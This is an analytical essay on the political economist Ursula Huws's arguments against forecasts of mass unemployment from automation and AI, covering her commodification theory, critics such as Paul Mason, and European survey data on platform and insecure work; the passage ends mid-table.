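# Ursula Huws on automation, AI and claims of mass job loss

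## Who Ursula Huws is and why she distrusts forecasts about work

Ursula Huws (born 1947) is a Welsh political economist who has studied technology and work since the 1970s. She is known for her early research into computerised offices and telework, and for the word "cybertariat", her name for workers across the world whose jobs depend on computers and telecommunications. She has long been sceptical of forecasts that machines and software will cause mass unemployment. She accepts that machines take jobs, but argues that forecasters count the jobs a machine may remove and miss the work that firms create, move, reorganise or leave to unpaid people.

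Huws states her argument most plainly in a 2017 article for the LSE Business Review blog. The news was then full of studies predicting that robots, driverless cars and other uses of AI would wipe out jobs from warehouses to law firms, yet British employment stood at a record 74.6 per cent and unemployment at 4.7 per cent. Huws found the situation familiar. Technologies that spread after earlier crises had displaced large numbers of people in older industries while new industries grew up around them, a pattern she calls "capitalism as usual". She does not call it painless. Each wave ruined some livelihoods for good, since the new work tended to appear in other places and go to other people. Her thesis concerns the total amount of work in the economy, and she does not offer it as reassurance to workers who lose their jobs.

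Huws's theory is that the new work comes from commodification, which means turning an activity or need that lay outside the market into something sold for profit. In *The Making of a cybertariat?*, Huws (2001) treats commodification as one of the two forces that drive capitalism, along with accumulation.

### From school books to word processors

Huws took a degree in art history and in 1970 went to work for a publisher of school materials. The starting salary in the trade was £750 a year, when the average man in a non-manual job earned £1,862. The low pay led her into the National Union of Journalists. In *The fading of the collective dream?*, a retrospective essay from the 1990s, she recalls how the first rumours of computerised typesetting reached the print unions. Activists feared that journalists would type their copy straight into the machine and put the typesetters out of work. This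 would weaken every other union too, since only the typesetters could stop a newspaper overnight. Nobody mentioned that the new machines required typing, which was normally a woman's job.

In 1976 Huws moved to a large company in the north of England. In the ladies' lavatory there, she found a young clerk doubled up with a headache, who blamed "them machines", the terminals she used to process invoices. Another department was about to get word processors. Huws saw that the technology would reach tens of thousands of women in offices as well as a few hundred male printers, and she began collecting everything she could find on it.

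She was also helping to set up the Leeds Trade Union and Community Resource and Information Centre, which supplied research to unions and local groups. In 1979 the Equal Opportunities Commission, the public body responsible for sex equality, paid the centre to study new technology and women's working lives. The latest employment figures were grouped by industry, not occupation, and earlier research on occupations had lumped men and women together, so she spent hours with a calculator and old censuses. In the written evidence, Huws noticed that one writer's tentative speculation became another's prediction, which a third then cited as an authority. Her distrust of forecasts seems to have started with this research.

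By 1982 she was in London, studying office work done at a distance. Les Mondes du Travail's *Le futur du travail* (2024), a French journal issue that opens with a long interview with her, credits her with inventing the word "teleworking". Huws herself says it was a clumsy translation of the French *télétravail*. For most of her life she lived on short contracts, part-time posts and consultancy. In 2009 she received a doctorate for her published work, and she later spent ten years as Professor of Labour and Globalisation at the University of Hertfordshire.

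Huws makes most of her argument in four books. *The Making of a Cybertariat* (2003) collects essays from the late 1970s onwards, and *Labor in the Global Digital Economy* (2014) continues with pieces from 2006 to 2013, as Huws explains in *Widersprüche der digitalen Ökonomie*, a German article on the contradictions of the digital economy. *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism* (2019) brings together decades of this research and deals directly with AI. *Reinventing the Welfare State* (2020) covers public policy and digital platforms. Platform work is paid work that people find, or that companies assign and manage, through a website or app.

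### Why forecasts fail

Olivier Frayssé, a professor of American civilisation, conducted the 2024 interview in English and published it in his own French translation. Huws tells him that experts who predicted the future of work have mostly been badly wrong. She blames the way people build forecasts more than the experts themselves.

Many forecasts are straight-line projections of the recent past. Huws's example is the mobile phone. In 1985 Vodafone predicted an eventual market of one million handsets. Ten years later only 7 per cent of the British population had one, but the share rose to about 25 per cent in 1998 and 46 per cent in 1999, when British shops sold a phone every four seconds. By 2004 the country had more mobile phones than people. Huws thinks that models that assume an S-shaped curve of adoption do not solve the problem.

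The example is a good one, but it does not only support Huws's argument. Seven per cent of some 58 million people is about four million, so the number had passed Vodafone's figure even in the slow decade. The company underestimated a new technology. Anyone who concludes from a slow start in offices today that few jobs will go may be making the same mistake.

Huws adds that forecasters' hopes and fears influence what they see. In the mid-twentieth century, secularists hoped religious practice would end and believers feared it would. Neither group expected the later fundamentalist revivals, which both may have helped to provoke. People react to change, others react to the reaction, and the outcome depends on who is stronger at the time. Her example from the world of work is the taxi-hailing company Uber, where a forecast based on the business plan would have missed the resistance and its results.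 Uber set out to replace employed drivers and independent cabbies with self-employed drivers who depended on its app. The taxi trade fought back, and under that pressure courts and legislatures moved to restore the standards Uber had challenged. When companies took the model into food delivery, the riders organised and often won employee status.

Huws also points to uses that designers never intended. The early mobile phone was supposed to replace the landline for the well-off, and City of London traders carried it as a status symbol. Drug dealers and pimps were early customers too, because they wanted to stay out of the telephone directory and keep their whereabouts secret. In Les Mondes du Travail, she extends the point to cybercrime and to the industries that have grown up to prevent hacking and extend surveillance, which employ people in jobs that no forecaster predicted in 1985.

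Inertia has a less visible effect. Most people keep using what still works until they have no choice, so firms and governments end up running the old system alongside the new one, as with analogue and digital radio, printed and electronic books, or shops and websites. This can add costs exactly where managers had hoped to save money.

Her last reason is specific to employment. Forecasters go through the present economy job by job, asking which jobs machines will remove or deskill. They treat the total number of jobs as fixed, and they cannot list occupations in industries that do not yet exist. They are also quick to call a trend good or bad without saying for whom, even though lower prices for customers may mean lower earnings for workers.

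This objection supports Huws's case more than the others do. Straight-line thinking, resistance, unforeseen uses and inertia make a forecast unreliable, but they could make it either too high or too low. Inertia in particular only delays change; a chain that runs shops alongside a website for ten years may still close the shops. A job-by-job count, by contrast, is biased towards job loss because it can subtract from the present stock of jobs but cannot add new ones. Even so, this does not establish how many new jobs the count leaves out. They might replace all the lost jobs or only a tenth of them.

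Frayssé asks whether a forecaster who allowed for all these things could do reasonably well. Huws says no, because there are far too many variables. She says researchers can instead study the forces at work and make that knowledge available to workers.

He also wonders whether alarm about jobs is ever false, since a frightened workforce is easier to manage whether or not robots take the jobs. Huws agrees and adds that seeing unemployed people also frightens employees. Threats can also provoke revolt, as Uber found. The exchange complicates her own phrase about alarms that never came true, because a prediction that turns out wrong can still hold down pay.

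### The microchip alarm of 1978

Huws relies most on a comparison with a documentary about the microprocessor, which BBC 2 broadcast on 31 March 1978 in its science series *Horizon*. *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978) showed a machine that read aloud to a blind man, a Fiat production line, word processors that gave secretaries standard paragraphs, computer-driven warehouses, automatic ploughing and a medical expert system. According to the billing, offices, shops and factories were already becoming more productive "in a way that will cost millions of jobs", and nobody was talking about it.

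The Leeds centre opened at about this time, and in its first week it received many letters and telephone calls, prompted by two articles on office technology, one of them in its own newsletter. Some callers had eyestrain or headaches from screen work, and others were afraid of losing their jobs. In the interview, Huws describes the film as a turning point in British opinion, which set off press articles predicting that computers would destroy millions of jobs. She finds these remarkably similar to the articles on robots in the 2010s and those on AI now. The film was less one-sided than its billing, as one segment presented the EMI body scanner as an example of the new industries and jobs that the chip made possible.

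It is hard to say whether the alarm was false, because the government did not count the jobs lost and gained. When an MP asked how many women and men had lost jobs to automation and how many had gained them, the minister replied that his department collected no figures on either, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. Another minister gave much the same answer later, on the ground that the separate effect of technology is difficult to identify, especially when employment levels are changing fast (Hansard, 1984). Britain had gone through a deep recession between the two answers, and unemployment had risen steeply for reasons that went well beyond the microchip.

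The best contemporary check was "Chips and Jobs", a survey by the Policy Studies Institute, an independent research body. According to NZPA-Reuter's 1985 news report *Technology accepted by British, says survey*, the main finding from 1,200 manufacturing workplaces was that new technology had eliminated relatively few jobs and unions had put up little opposition. This supports Huws, but less strongly than it appears to, because much of the fear in Leeds concerned offices rather than manufacturing, and a survey of workplaces cannot include those that have closed.

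If the alarms of 1978 and of the 2010s, when the worry was robots, were both wrong, people should be slower to believe the next one. But those errors can't show that the next alarm is mistaken, because the microprocessor and present-day AI may differ in how much human work they can do and how fast. Similar headlines don't show that the technologies are similar. Huws is aware of this difficulty, at least on a related subject. Standard employment, meaning a permanent and usually full-time job with one employer, has held up in Europe despite four decades of claims that it was dying. She asks whether the people making those claims have been crying wolf or whether the wolf is finally here, and she leaves the question open.

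### What Huws herself predicted

Huws herself once warned that new technology would destroy jobs. In November 1979 she and Jude Stoddart wrote a two-page leaflet, *Women and new technology*, for the Yorkshire and Humberside regional socialist feminist conference. They predicted "fewer jobs for women, and higher unemployment all round". Women did most of the information processing in shops, banks and offices, where word processors and cash machines were arriving. In factories they did the fiddly assembly work that disappeared when one electrical part replaced scores of mechanical ones. Service industries had once taken in people displaced from manufacturing, but Huws and Stoddart argued that they no longer could, because technology was destroying service jobs too.

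Such fears were respectable at the time. Hansard (1982) records an MP citing an estimate by the Equal Opportunities Commission that 170,000 office jobs would be lost by 1990. In December 1982 the Commission published *New technology and women's employment* (Huws, 1982), a set of case studies from West Yorkshire. *The Guardian* reported on Huws's work in January 1983 under the headline "Technology 'cuts jobs for women'".

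The leaflet predicted that jobs would disappear through voluntary redundancy and through employers not replacing women who left. Henwood and Wyatt describe the same process in *Managing Technological Change*, a 1980s review of Western Europe and Canada. Unions won promises of no redundancies, which protected the people already in post. The promises did not protect jobs with high turnover, including many women's jobs, because employers waited for people to leave. Since such losses involve no dismissals, they are easy to overlook when someone later declares an alarm false.

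The leaflet's forecast for total employment, however, is hard to reconcile with the record employment that Huws herself cited in 2017. It went wrong in the way she now describes, predicting that machines would take over existing service jobs without foreseeing what else people would do. In the 2024 interview she names other writers of the period who warned of mass unemployment but does not mention her own leaflet, which would have been her best example.

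Her view changed in two steps. By the early 1980s, case studies had persuaded her that the effects of information technology on women's jobs were "far more diverse" than simple Marxist analyses had predicted. Some employers broke jobs down into their simplest parts, while others needed typists to learn many new skills, and evening classes in word processing had long waiting lists. These studies changed her view of the content of jobs, but her view of their number changed through theory and thinking about housework. Huws remembers socialist economists who could not imagine what would drive the next boom, since robots do not buy cars, and who refused to consider that automating housework might play a part. In a 1985 article, she argued that capitalism keeps drawing unpaid household activities into the money economy and that each wave of technology generates new commodities. In her retrospective,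 she mentions no employment figures that changed her mind.

Other parts of the leaflet have needed less revision. Its complaints included the extra unpaid work that automated services push onto customers, the isolation and low pay of women working at terminals at home, and the transfer of electronics assembly to South East Asia, where firms paid as little as 40p a day. She has written ever since about work that companies shift, pay less for or stop paying for.

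Huws's present position is awkward, because if the future of work has too many variables to predict, nobody can predict that the jobs will come back either. Frederik Anseel, a business school academic, also considers long-range labour forecasts hopeless. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why it’s unwise to make long-term labour market forecasts*, he suggests that people asked forty years ago which skills would matter most would have said coding or data analysis, but the answer turned out to be social skills. Yet in 2017 Huws called it "a much more likely scenario" that vast new industries would grow up to build robots, with service jobs to design, distribute and maintain them. This is a forecast, though it has no dates or numbers. The failures of other forecasters cannot support it, so it depends on her account of how capitalism finds new things to sell.

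## Why Huws expects new industries to create new work

Huws's account starts from competition between firms. In her 2017 LSE article, she describes capitalism as a messy collection of capitalists who fight for market share, try out business models and often fail. She suggests that people find it easy to imagine capitalism ending partly because they think of it as a monolithic system. In a crisis, when many firms are close to bankruptcy, some seize on a technology that may have existed for years and use it to cut wages, sell something new or enter another market. Each firm acts for its own reasons, and nobody decides how many people the whole economy will employ.

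### Which workers firms replace first

Firms automate first where labour is expensive, usually because the skills are scarce or the workers are well organised. Huws is therefore not surprised that digital technology reached skilled printers early, or that robots went first into car factories. She told Ling (2026), in *Braverman and the Long Arc of Labor Process Theory*, that employers rarely install new technology in earnest until a financial crisis gives them a reason, and that they then start with the best-organised workers, who cost the most and resist the most. After the crisis of 1973, highly paid men in the print trade had to move to the keyboards that low-paid women already used in offices, so employers had a cheaper workforce available.

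In *Logged labour*, the paper behind the LSE article, Huws (2016) describes how the specialist knowledge of printers and skilled machine-tool operators, often protected by long apprenticeships, became redundant almost overnight. Digital products replaced the typewriter, the stencil duplicator and the old cash register, and whole industries all but vanished with them. Other industries and occupations took their place.

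Cost also explains why firms may not adopt a machine that works. Paul Thompson, who studies work and employment, does not discuss Huws, but his argument fits hers. In *Capitalism, Technology and Work*, Thompson (2020) argues that hospitality, warehousing and platform companies operate on low margins and depend on flexible, intensively used labour, so robots would often be an expensive irrelevance. Low pay is therefore part of what protects these workers' jobs, and only until the machines become cheap enough.

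### What happens when rivals copy the machines

The first firm to automate can make a lot of money, because its costs fall while the market price stays the same. Then the technology goes on general sale, competitors buy it at the lowest price they can find, and the market price starts to fall.

Suppose a firm sells 100,000 kettles a year and pays each worker £30,000. All the figures are invented, and sales stay the same throughout.

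| | Before automation | First firm automates | Rivals have copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per kettle | £12 | £3 | £3 |
| Materials per kettle | £6 | £6 | £6 |
| Machinery per kettle | £2 | £5 | £5 |
| Unit cost | £20 | £14 | £14 |
| Price | £22 | £22 | £16 |
| Profit per kettle | £2 | £8 | £2 |
| Profit per year | £200,000 | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| Workers | 40 | 10 | 10 |

A rival that kept the old method would lose £4 on every kettle at the new price, so it must adopt the machines or close. Once every rival has adopted them, the extra profit disappears and customers benefit from the lower price.

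To employ all 30 workers on kettles again, the firm would have to sell 400,000 a year, four times as many as before, after cutting the price by only 27 per cent. The workers might find jobs elsewhere, and the money the firm saves on wages could help pay for them. It now spends £900,000 a year less on wages, of which £300,000 goes to the suppliers of the machines and £600,000 stays with customers through lower prices. If all of this money ended up as wages at the old rate, it would pay for 30 jobs: 10 in making and servicing machines, and 20 in producing whatever the customers bought next. But some of it may go into profits, rent, savings or imports, and the new jobs may be in another country.

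Huws says in the LSE article that there is "no conceivable business model" that would keep factories where robots do everything profitable for long, even leaving aside the need for people to assemble and maintain the robots. If any firm can buy the same robots, no firm gains an advantage from them, and only firms that keep innovating can escape the price war.

This goes further than the competition argument allows. The kettle firm still makes £2 a kettle after everyone has automated, and in principle it could do so with no workers. Competition removes the extra profit and leaves an ordinary return on the investment. Huws's conclusion that profit would disappear depends on a premise from Marx, which she does not state in the article and which some economists reject. Martin Upchurch, another writer on technology and labour, explains that in Marx's theory only living labour, meaning people at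 work, creates new value, while machines and materials create none. On this view, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what they are paid, so an economy without workers would have no source of profit.

The first firm's advantage may also last longer than in the example. Thompson cites a finding that the hundred largest British firms took 23 per cent of revenue, a share that had risen by a quarter since 2003–4. Huws partly allows for this in a 2015 article, *iCapitalism and the Cybertariat*, which says that large companies protect their intellectual property and keep developing complex products that rivals cannot easily imitate. They need skilled and creative staff to do this, and those staff gain some bargaining power while other workers lose theirs. Few of these new jobs will suit someone who used to assemble kettles.

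Much of the new work that Huws forecast in 2017 would come from the machines themselves, because robots, like laptops and phones, will soon be obsolete and need replacing. People will also have to deal with new safety hazards. But firms buy machines to save on wages, so if building and servicing a machine took as much labour, at the same pay, as it replaced, they would usually have no reason to buy it. Most of the replacement jobs therefore have to come from new products, which is why her theory of commodification matters.

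### From laundries to washing machines

Huws told Ling that she took the idea partly from Harry Braverman, an American trade unionist. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* treated technology as part of a process that could turn all kinds of goods and services into commodities, and Huws applied this to the home. In *iCapitalism and the Cybertariat*, she argues that capitalism survives its crises because, just as markets seem saturated and profits are failing, firms find another part of life to build products around.

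Her main historical example is electricity. In the early twentieth century, its spread allowed manufacturers to sell vacuum cleaners, washing machines and refrigerators for housework, and radios, phonographs and film projectors for entertainment. The entertainment machines needed a supply of records and films. All this created paid work. It also made households more dependent on wages, since they had appliances to pay for, and life became harder for anyone without the appliances.

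In *Eating us out of house and home*, Huws (2018) traces such products back to reproductive labour, the work of keeping people alive and able to work, such as cooking and childcare. Richer households had long paid servants to do it. By the nineteenth century companies were selling some of it as a service, such as laundry. Factories then sold washing machines, which replaced many laundries. The factory jobs were in different places from the service jobs they displaced and involved very different work, and later automation and outsourcing sent some of them to lower-wage countries. Meanwhile, customers were doing the washing again without pay. When Huws told a workshop of socialist economists in 1978 that washing machines created extra housework, the men present objected that washing machines were a good thing.

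The laundry example supports Huws's complaint about job-by-job forecasts, because a forecaster who counted laundry workers in 1900 would have missed the appliance industry. However, she does not compare the laundry jobs lost with the factory jobs gained, and the growth of the appliance industry helped to destroy the laundry industry.

Huws's examples are less reassuring about how soon new work would arrive. In the LSE article, she links new electrical and entertainment industries to the crash of 1929, computerisation to the energy crisis of 1973, and the growth of the Internet to the stock market crash of 1987. Mass unemployment lasted for much of the 1930s in Britain and the United States, even as people were buying radios and refrigerators. Someone who lost a job in 1930 could have waited years for the recovery, and Huws does not estimate how long the wait might be next time.

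### Four places to find new commodities

By 2015 Huws had identified four fields in which firms were creating commodities on a large scale: biology, art and culture, public services, and sociality. Biology covers drugs and genetically engineered food made from plants, animals and their DNA. She mentions biology only briefly because she has not researched it.

Art and culture have been for sale for centuries, but Huws argues that the companies selling them are now larger and have different reasons for doing so. Amazon and Apple could use books and music to sell Kindles and iPhones, so they cared more about a large catalogue than about the profit on any one title. Writers and musicians became "content producers" for another industry, and most earned less while a few stars did well.

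Public services need more preparation before contractors can take them over. Huws explained the steps to Lewis (2011), in *Crisis as Capitalist Opportunity*. Managers first write down what experienced staff know and turn it into standard procedures. They can then set targets, such as a number of hip replacements or care visits, and manage the work by results. After that, a government can hand the work to any contractor that meets the targets. By 2007 this outsourcing accounted for 6 per cent of British GDP, more than the food and drink industry. Downey (2015), in *Ursula Huws. Labor in the Global Digital Economy*, a review of her 2014 book, points out that, on her account, privatisation is more about enlarging public services as a place to make profits than about shrinking them.

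Sociality means the ordinary human need to talk, joke, flirt and keep in touch. Huws describes schoolchildren walking down a street together, each talking loudly on the phone to someone elsewhere. A conversation that used to be free now earns money for a phone company, and often for advertisers too. Phones also depend on the work of miners, assembly workers, software engineers, call-centre staff, and the people who lay cables and run power stations. Quille, in *Labour in the global digital economy*, finds her too gloomy, because phones also relieve boredom and loneliness and have helped people to organise protests. He is criticising her view of the quality of social life and does not dispute her economic point.

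Of the four fields, sociality best supports her argument about jobs, because companies built large industries on something people had done for nothing. Public services support it least. A payroll clerk who moves from a council to a contractor does the same work for a different employer, and Huws told Lewis that contractors often take over the existing staff instead of dismissing them. Huws (2011) recognises this difference in *Crisis as Capitalist Opportunity*, the essay behind that interview, where she calls the commodification of public services "secondary primitive accumulation" to distinguish it from making commodities out of nature or out of activities beyond the money economy. Similarly, when a platform signs up window cleaners and dog-walkers who used to work for cash, it brings existing work into the formal economy. Huws tends to infer new employment from new sources of profit without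 measuring either, although new sources of profit do not always create jobs.

### The dispute with Paul Mason

Paul Mason, a British journalist, thinks this cycle of crisis and renewal has broken down. In the LSE article, Huws names him as an example of those who believe this time will be different. In *The End of Capitalism Has Begun* (2015), Mason argues that information technology is leading towards "postcapitalism", an economy in which much production takes place outside the market. A song or an aircraft design costs money to create but almost nothing to copy, so competition should push its price towards zero, and companies form monopolies to protect themselves. Earlier upswings combined automation with higher wages and higher-value consumption, but Mason says the new technology does not require firms to re-employ the old workforce in new jobs. Left Futures' *No, robots are not going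 to take all the jobs* (2017) quotes his view that information technology prevents capitalism's "normal adaptation process".

Mason and Huws both think that machines anyone can copy will destroy profits. Huws concludes that firms will move into new lines of business, while Mason thinks they are running out of new lines to enter. *Will there be Postcapitalism?*, the economist Branko Milanovic's review of Mason's book, reports that Mason accepts that companies will try to commercialise daily life but believes that people will tolerate only so much of it. To commercialise it completely, Mason argues, companies would have to treat people who kiss for free the way poachers were treated in the nineteenth century.

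Milanovic disagrees, arguing that people have learned to put a price on their own time and relationships and take part in commodification willingly. Huws's example of the schoolchildren supports his argument, because they preferred to use their phones and no company had to forbid them to talk to each other. Milanovic's own examples are less convincing. He imagines neighbours who charge each other for watching the children, which would not obviously provide a living for anyone who had lost a full-time wage.

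Huws's earlier work partly answers the argument about free copying, which she does not take up in the LSE article. People need devices, cables and electricity to use a free file, and companies charge for all of them. Thompson also doubts that free copying has taken over the economy. Of the world's fifty largest companies by revenue in 2018, sixteen were in finance, nine in energy or extraction and seven in cars, and Apple and Amazon were the only technology giants. He concedes that a ranking by market value would look somewhat different. Mason uses market value in *The new spirit of postcapitalism* and counts seven technology monopolies in the top ten.

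In that later article, Mason says that information machines can replace people faster than they create skilled jobs, leaving millions of low-paid jobs that "do not need to exist". He and Huws therefore both expect a great deal of paid work to continue. Huws expects it to come from new industries, while Mason attributes it to low wages that make people cheap to employ. A high employment rate is consistent with either explanation.

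### The falling rate of profit

Some Marxists also object that Huws misses the cause of the crises. In *Marxism 2.0*, a review of her 2014 book in *International Socialism*, Rose (2017) agrees that capital expands by commodifying more of life. But Rose calls the theory "limited" as an account of crisis, partly because it does not acknowledge or explain the long-term decline in the rate of profit.

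The objection rests on the same premise as Huws's claim about robot factories, that only living labour creates new value. In another invented example, a firm spends £50 on machines and materials and £50 on wages, and its workers produce surplus value equal to their wages. The firm makes £50 on an outlay of £100, a rate of 50 per cent. If it instead spends £80 on machines and materials and £20 on wages, the surplus falls to £20 and the rate to 20 per cent. Cheaper machines or more intense work could offset the fall, but if mechanisation continues across the economy, the theory predicts that profitability will tend to decline. New industries would then bring only temporary relief, because competition would force them to mechanise too.

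Huws does not seem to have replied to Rose in print. Six years earlier, she had at least acknowledged the problem when she told Lewis that a falling rate of profit and excessive accumulation bring on capitalism's recurrent crises. But she explained it using the argument of Rosa Luxemburg, the early twentieth-century Marxist, that workers can never buy everything they produce because their wages add up to less than its value. New markets help with that shortage of customers, but they do not address the problem in Rose's theory, which is a shrinking source of profit in production.

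Marxists disagree about whether an answer is needed. *Capitalist Crises and the Crisis This Time* (2011), an essay in the yearbook *Socialist Register*, criticises the habit of presenting the falling rate of profit as an economic law, and notes that Marxist theorists long neglected or rejected it. Huws cannot dismiss it so easily, because the premise behind it is her only good reason for ruling out a profitable factory run by robots. If Rose is right, each recovery may be weaker than the last and create fewer jobs, even though firms keep inventing new products.

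### Whether the planet can sustain it

There may also be a physical limit. Huws ends the LSE article by saying that the universe is full of opportunities for commodification, from the DNA of plants to outer space, and then asks, without answering, "can the planet sustain them?" She had told Lewis that capital constantly needs new raw materials and new places to dump its waste, and that the output of physical goods was growing despite talk of a "weightless economy". In *iCapitalism and the Cybertariat* she cites estimates that information and communications technologies used between 930 and 1,500 billion kilowatt hours of energy in 2013.

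Her question matters for employment because some of the jobs she expects depend on machines that soon become obsolete. Robots that lasted thirty years would use fewer materials but leave less work for the people who build them. Repair and recycling might replace some of that work.

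## What surveys and case studies show about moved, insecure and unpaid work

Huws's own fieldwork is mostly about where existing work goes, who does it and on what terms, and much less about how many jobs new industries create. If a British firm moves its back office abroad, British figures show job losses, although people still do the work. If a supermarket makes customers scan their own shopping, the work still gets done, but nobody is paid for it.

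### Telework and offshoring

Huws, Spencer and colleagues (2017) recall in *Work in the European Gig Economy* that policymakers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted to know how many people worked remotely, but researchers could not simply ask people, "Are you a teleworker?" Teleworkers went by many names, including "telecommuters" and "flexiworkers", so the answer depended on what people thought the word meant. A precise definition would have baffled the public, and it would not have separated someone who worked at home every day from someone who did so once a month. Researchers therefore asked separately where people worked, what technology they used and how much time they spent working this way, then combined the answers into types of telework. Once labour force surveys included these questions, statisticians could track the growth of each type.

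Huws studied the relocation of work in EMERGENCE, a European research project that began in 2000. Huws and O'Regan (2001), in *eWork in Europe*, surveyed employers in 18 countries about homeworking, remote back offices, call centres and work that they outsourced over electronic links. The project team also studied 62 cases in which an organisation had moved or outsourced work, examining both where the work left and where it went. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Jobs on the Move* sorts these cases into eight types. Relocation made heavy demands on staff in both places, and some organisations had to overhaul their whole way of working.

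The project's final report, *When Work Takes Flight* (Huws, 2003), described a new global division of labour in which people could process digitised information anywhere that had the right skills and infrastructure. *Catching a Butterfly?* (Standen, 2007), which compared the European survey with an Australian one from 2002, found, however, that relocated work still tended to follow traditional regional and national patterns.

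These studies support Huws's complaint that forecasters confuse a job disappearing from one place with it disappearing altogether. But the case studies cover only organisations that had moved work, so they cannot show how often a lost job reappears elsewhere. They are also more than twenty years old.

### Counting platform workers

Huws faced the same problem of definition when studying platform work. Between January 2016 and April 2017, her team surveyed people in Britain, Sweden, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Italy. The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned about 2,000 people online in each country. It matched the samples to the national population by age, sex, region and usually working status, and weighted the results to correct small imbalances.

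In the 2017 report, Huws and colleagues estimated that the share of adults who earned more than half their income from platforms ranged from 1.6 per cent in the Netherlands to 5.1 per cent in Italy, with Britain at 2.7 per cent. These percentages represent small numbers of respondents, about 34 in the Dutch case.

The 2.5 per cent figure in Huws's LSE article seems to come from the first five countries. Huws (2016), in *Making the gig economy work*, had already written that one worker in forty in those countries relied on platforms for most of their income. Weighting the five national estimates by population does give 2.5 per cent, but this is a share of all adults, including people without a job, rather than of workers.

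The team later added six countries and repeated the British survey. *The Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Huws, Spencer and colleagues, 2019) reports on all 14 surveys in 13 countries. The share of adults who did platform work at least once a week ranged from 4.7 per cent in Britain in 2016 to 28.5 per cent in Czechia in 2019. The British share had doubled to 9.6 per cent by 2019. Differences in the samples may explain part of the gap between countries, since younger people do more of this work and the Czech survey stopped at age 55, compared with 75 in Britain.

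Most platform workers used platforms to top up other earnings. In every country, the largest group got less than a tenth of their income this way, and no more than 12 per cent relied on it for all their income. The team's 39 interviewees included an Estonian civil servant who drove passengers part-time and a British delivery driver who looked for platform jobs on the way home so that his van would not be empty. A woman in Britain who cleaned full-time for an agency on the minimum wage did more cleaning through a platform because she needed the money.

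Extra hours for people who already have jobs do not show that displaced workers have found new ones. The researchers also could not tell whether the growth in Britain was additional work or cash-in-hand work that had moved online. They thought additional work was more likely for household services, but the evidence they cite is a *Daily Mail* report on demand for cleaners.

### What an online sample can show

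An online survey reaches only people who use the Internet, and it may attract those who use it most, who are also more likely to find work there. This makes it harder to establish what share of the whole population does platform work, but a good sample can still show who does it and how they combine it with other jobs.

Huws and colleagues tested this with a face-to-face survey of 1,794 people in Britain and a telephone survey of 1,205 in Switzerland. In Britain, 4.7 per cent did weekly platform work in the online survey and 4.9 per cent in the face-to-face one. In Switzerland, the figures were 10.0 per cent online and 4.4 per cent by telephone. The researchers attribute the Swiss gap to the telephone method, because interviewers had to read out complicated questions written for a screen. They conclude that the online surveys probably did not exaggerate much.

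The British match is weaker support than it looks, because the online survey took place in January 2016 and the face-to-face survey in spring 2017, and the team says platform work was growing fast in that period. If the growth was steady, an online survey in spring 2017 would have found about 6.5 per cent. The two Swiss surveys took place within weeks of each other and gave different results.

Newer surveys mostly give lower figures. Eurostat's *Employment statistics* (2023) reports on a 2022 pilot that added questions to the official labour force survey in 17 countries. Only 3.0 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 had done at least an hour of platform work in the past year, even though the definition included selling goods and renting out rooms, which Huws's team counted separately. About a fifth of them had done any in the past month, and just over half of that fifth earned less than a quarter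 of their income from it. So at most about 0.3 per cent of the age group got more than half their income from platforms in that month.

Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* (2026) cites two more recent surveys, one by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and one by EU-OSHA, the European agency for safety and health at work. Brave New Europe's *Half of EU platform workers have hourly earnings below the minimum wage* reports another by the European Trade Union Institute.

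| Survey | Any platform work | Platforms as main source of income or main job |
|---|---|---|
| Huws's team, five countries, 2016 | 9 to 19% of adults | 2.5% of adults |
| European Trade Union Institute | 4.3% of workers | 1.1% of workers |
| Eurostat, 2022 | 3.0% of people aged 15–64 | at most 0.3% |
| Joint Research Centre, 2024–25 | 2.7% of respondents | about 0.5% |
| EU-OSHA, 2025 | 5% of workers | 3% of workers |

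The surveys differ in their definitions, countries and reference periods, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The EU-OSHA result is close to Huws's and the others are well below it. The Council of the European Union's *Digital platform workers in the EU* gives a much larger total of 28.3 million people, more than twice the 12 million corresponding to the trade union institute's 4.3 per cent. There is no settled figure, but most of these surveys suggest that few Europeans live mainly on platform work.

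### Stable totals and unstable lives

Standard employment has largely held its share. In the interview with Les Mondes du Travail, Huws gives figures for 2021, which she attributes to a 2022 European Commission report by Schoukens on social protection for the self-employed. Permanent full-time employees made up 61 per cent of the total and permanent part-time employees 12 per cent. Temporary employees made up 16 per cent, "8 per cent full-time and 4 per cent part-time", and the self-employed 14 per cent.

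Eight and four add up to 12, not the 16 per cent given for temporary work. With 16 per cent, all the categories together come to 103. With 12 per cent they come to 99, and rounding would explain the difference from 100. According to the Council of the European Union, almost 40 per cent of people in employment, or 77 million, had temporary contracts, worked part-time or were self-employed in 2021. Huws's figures for these groups add up to 38 per cent if temporary work is 12 per cent and 42 per cent if it is 16, so the 16 is probably a misprint for 12. The interview also describes the figures as shares of the working-age population, but they must be shares of people in employment, because they leave no room for anyone without a job.

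The trend is less clear than the total. According to Eurofound, the self-employed share in the EU has not risen since the start of the century. But Jara and Tumino, writing about the spread of non-standard work in advanced economies over two decades, note that the share of permanent full-time jobs fell by 4 percentage points. This decline is real but much smaller than the collapse many writers expected.

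Huws doubts that the stable figures mean people's lives are stable. The self-employed total has held steady, but fewer self-employed people employ staff and more work alone. About a fifth of those who work alone are at risk of depending on a single client and living in poverty.

A reader commenting on the LSE article took this doubt further and used it to argue against her. As a young manager at a Unilever soap factory in the 1990s, the reader had handed out awards for fifty years' service. The reader argued that such careers were ending and that employment now stayed high because displaced workers took worse jobs. A car worker from a productive, well-paid assembly line might become an assistant manager in a shop, a self-employed delivery driver or a hospital porter. If enough people did this, national productivity would stall and inequality would grow while unemployment stayed low.

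The comment offers no data, but it identifies a weakness in the evidence Huws used in 2017. Someone who loses a permanent full-time job and takes another at two-thirds of the pay counts as a permanent full-time employee both times. To test the reader's claim, researchers would have to follow the same people for years after they lost their jobs. Huws had conceded that new jobs often go to other people in other places, so the claim is compatible with her view. But if the reader is right, record employment is weak evidence of how well displaced workers recover.

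### Consumption work

Some work drops out of the employment figures when companies pass it to their customers as unpaid tasks, such as self-service checkout. Huws calls this "consumption work". In the interview with Les Mondes du Travail, she places it in a classification of all labour. She asks whether the work is paid, and whether it is reproductive or, in the Marxist sense, productive (yielding surplus value for an employer). Laundry can illustrate the six categories.

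| Kind of work | Example | Paid? | Does it produce surplus value? |
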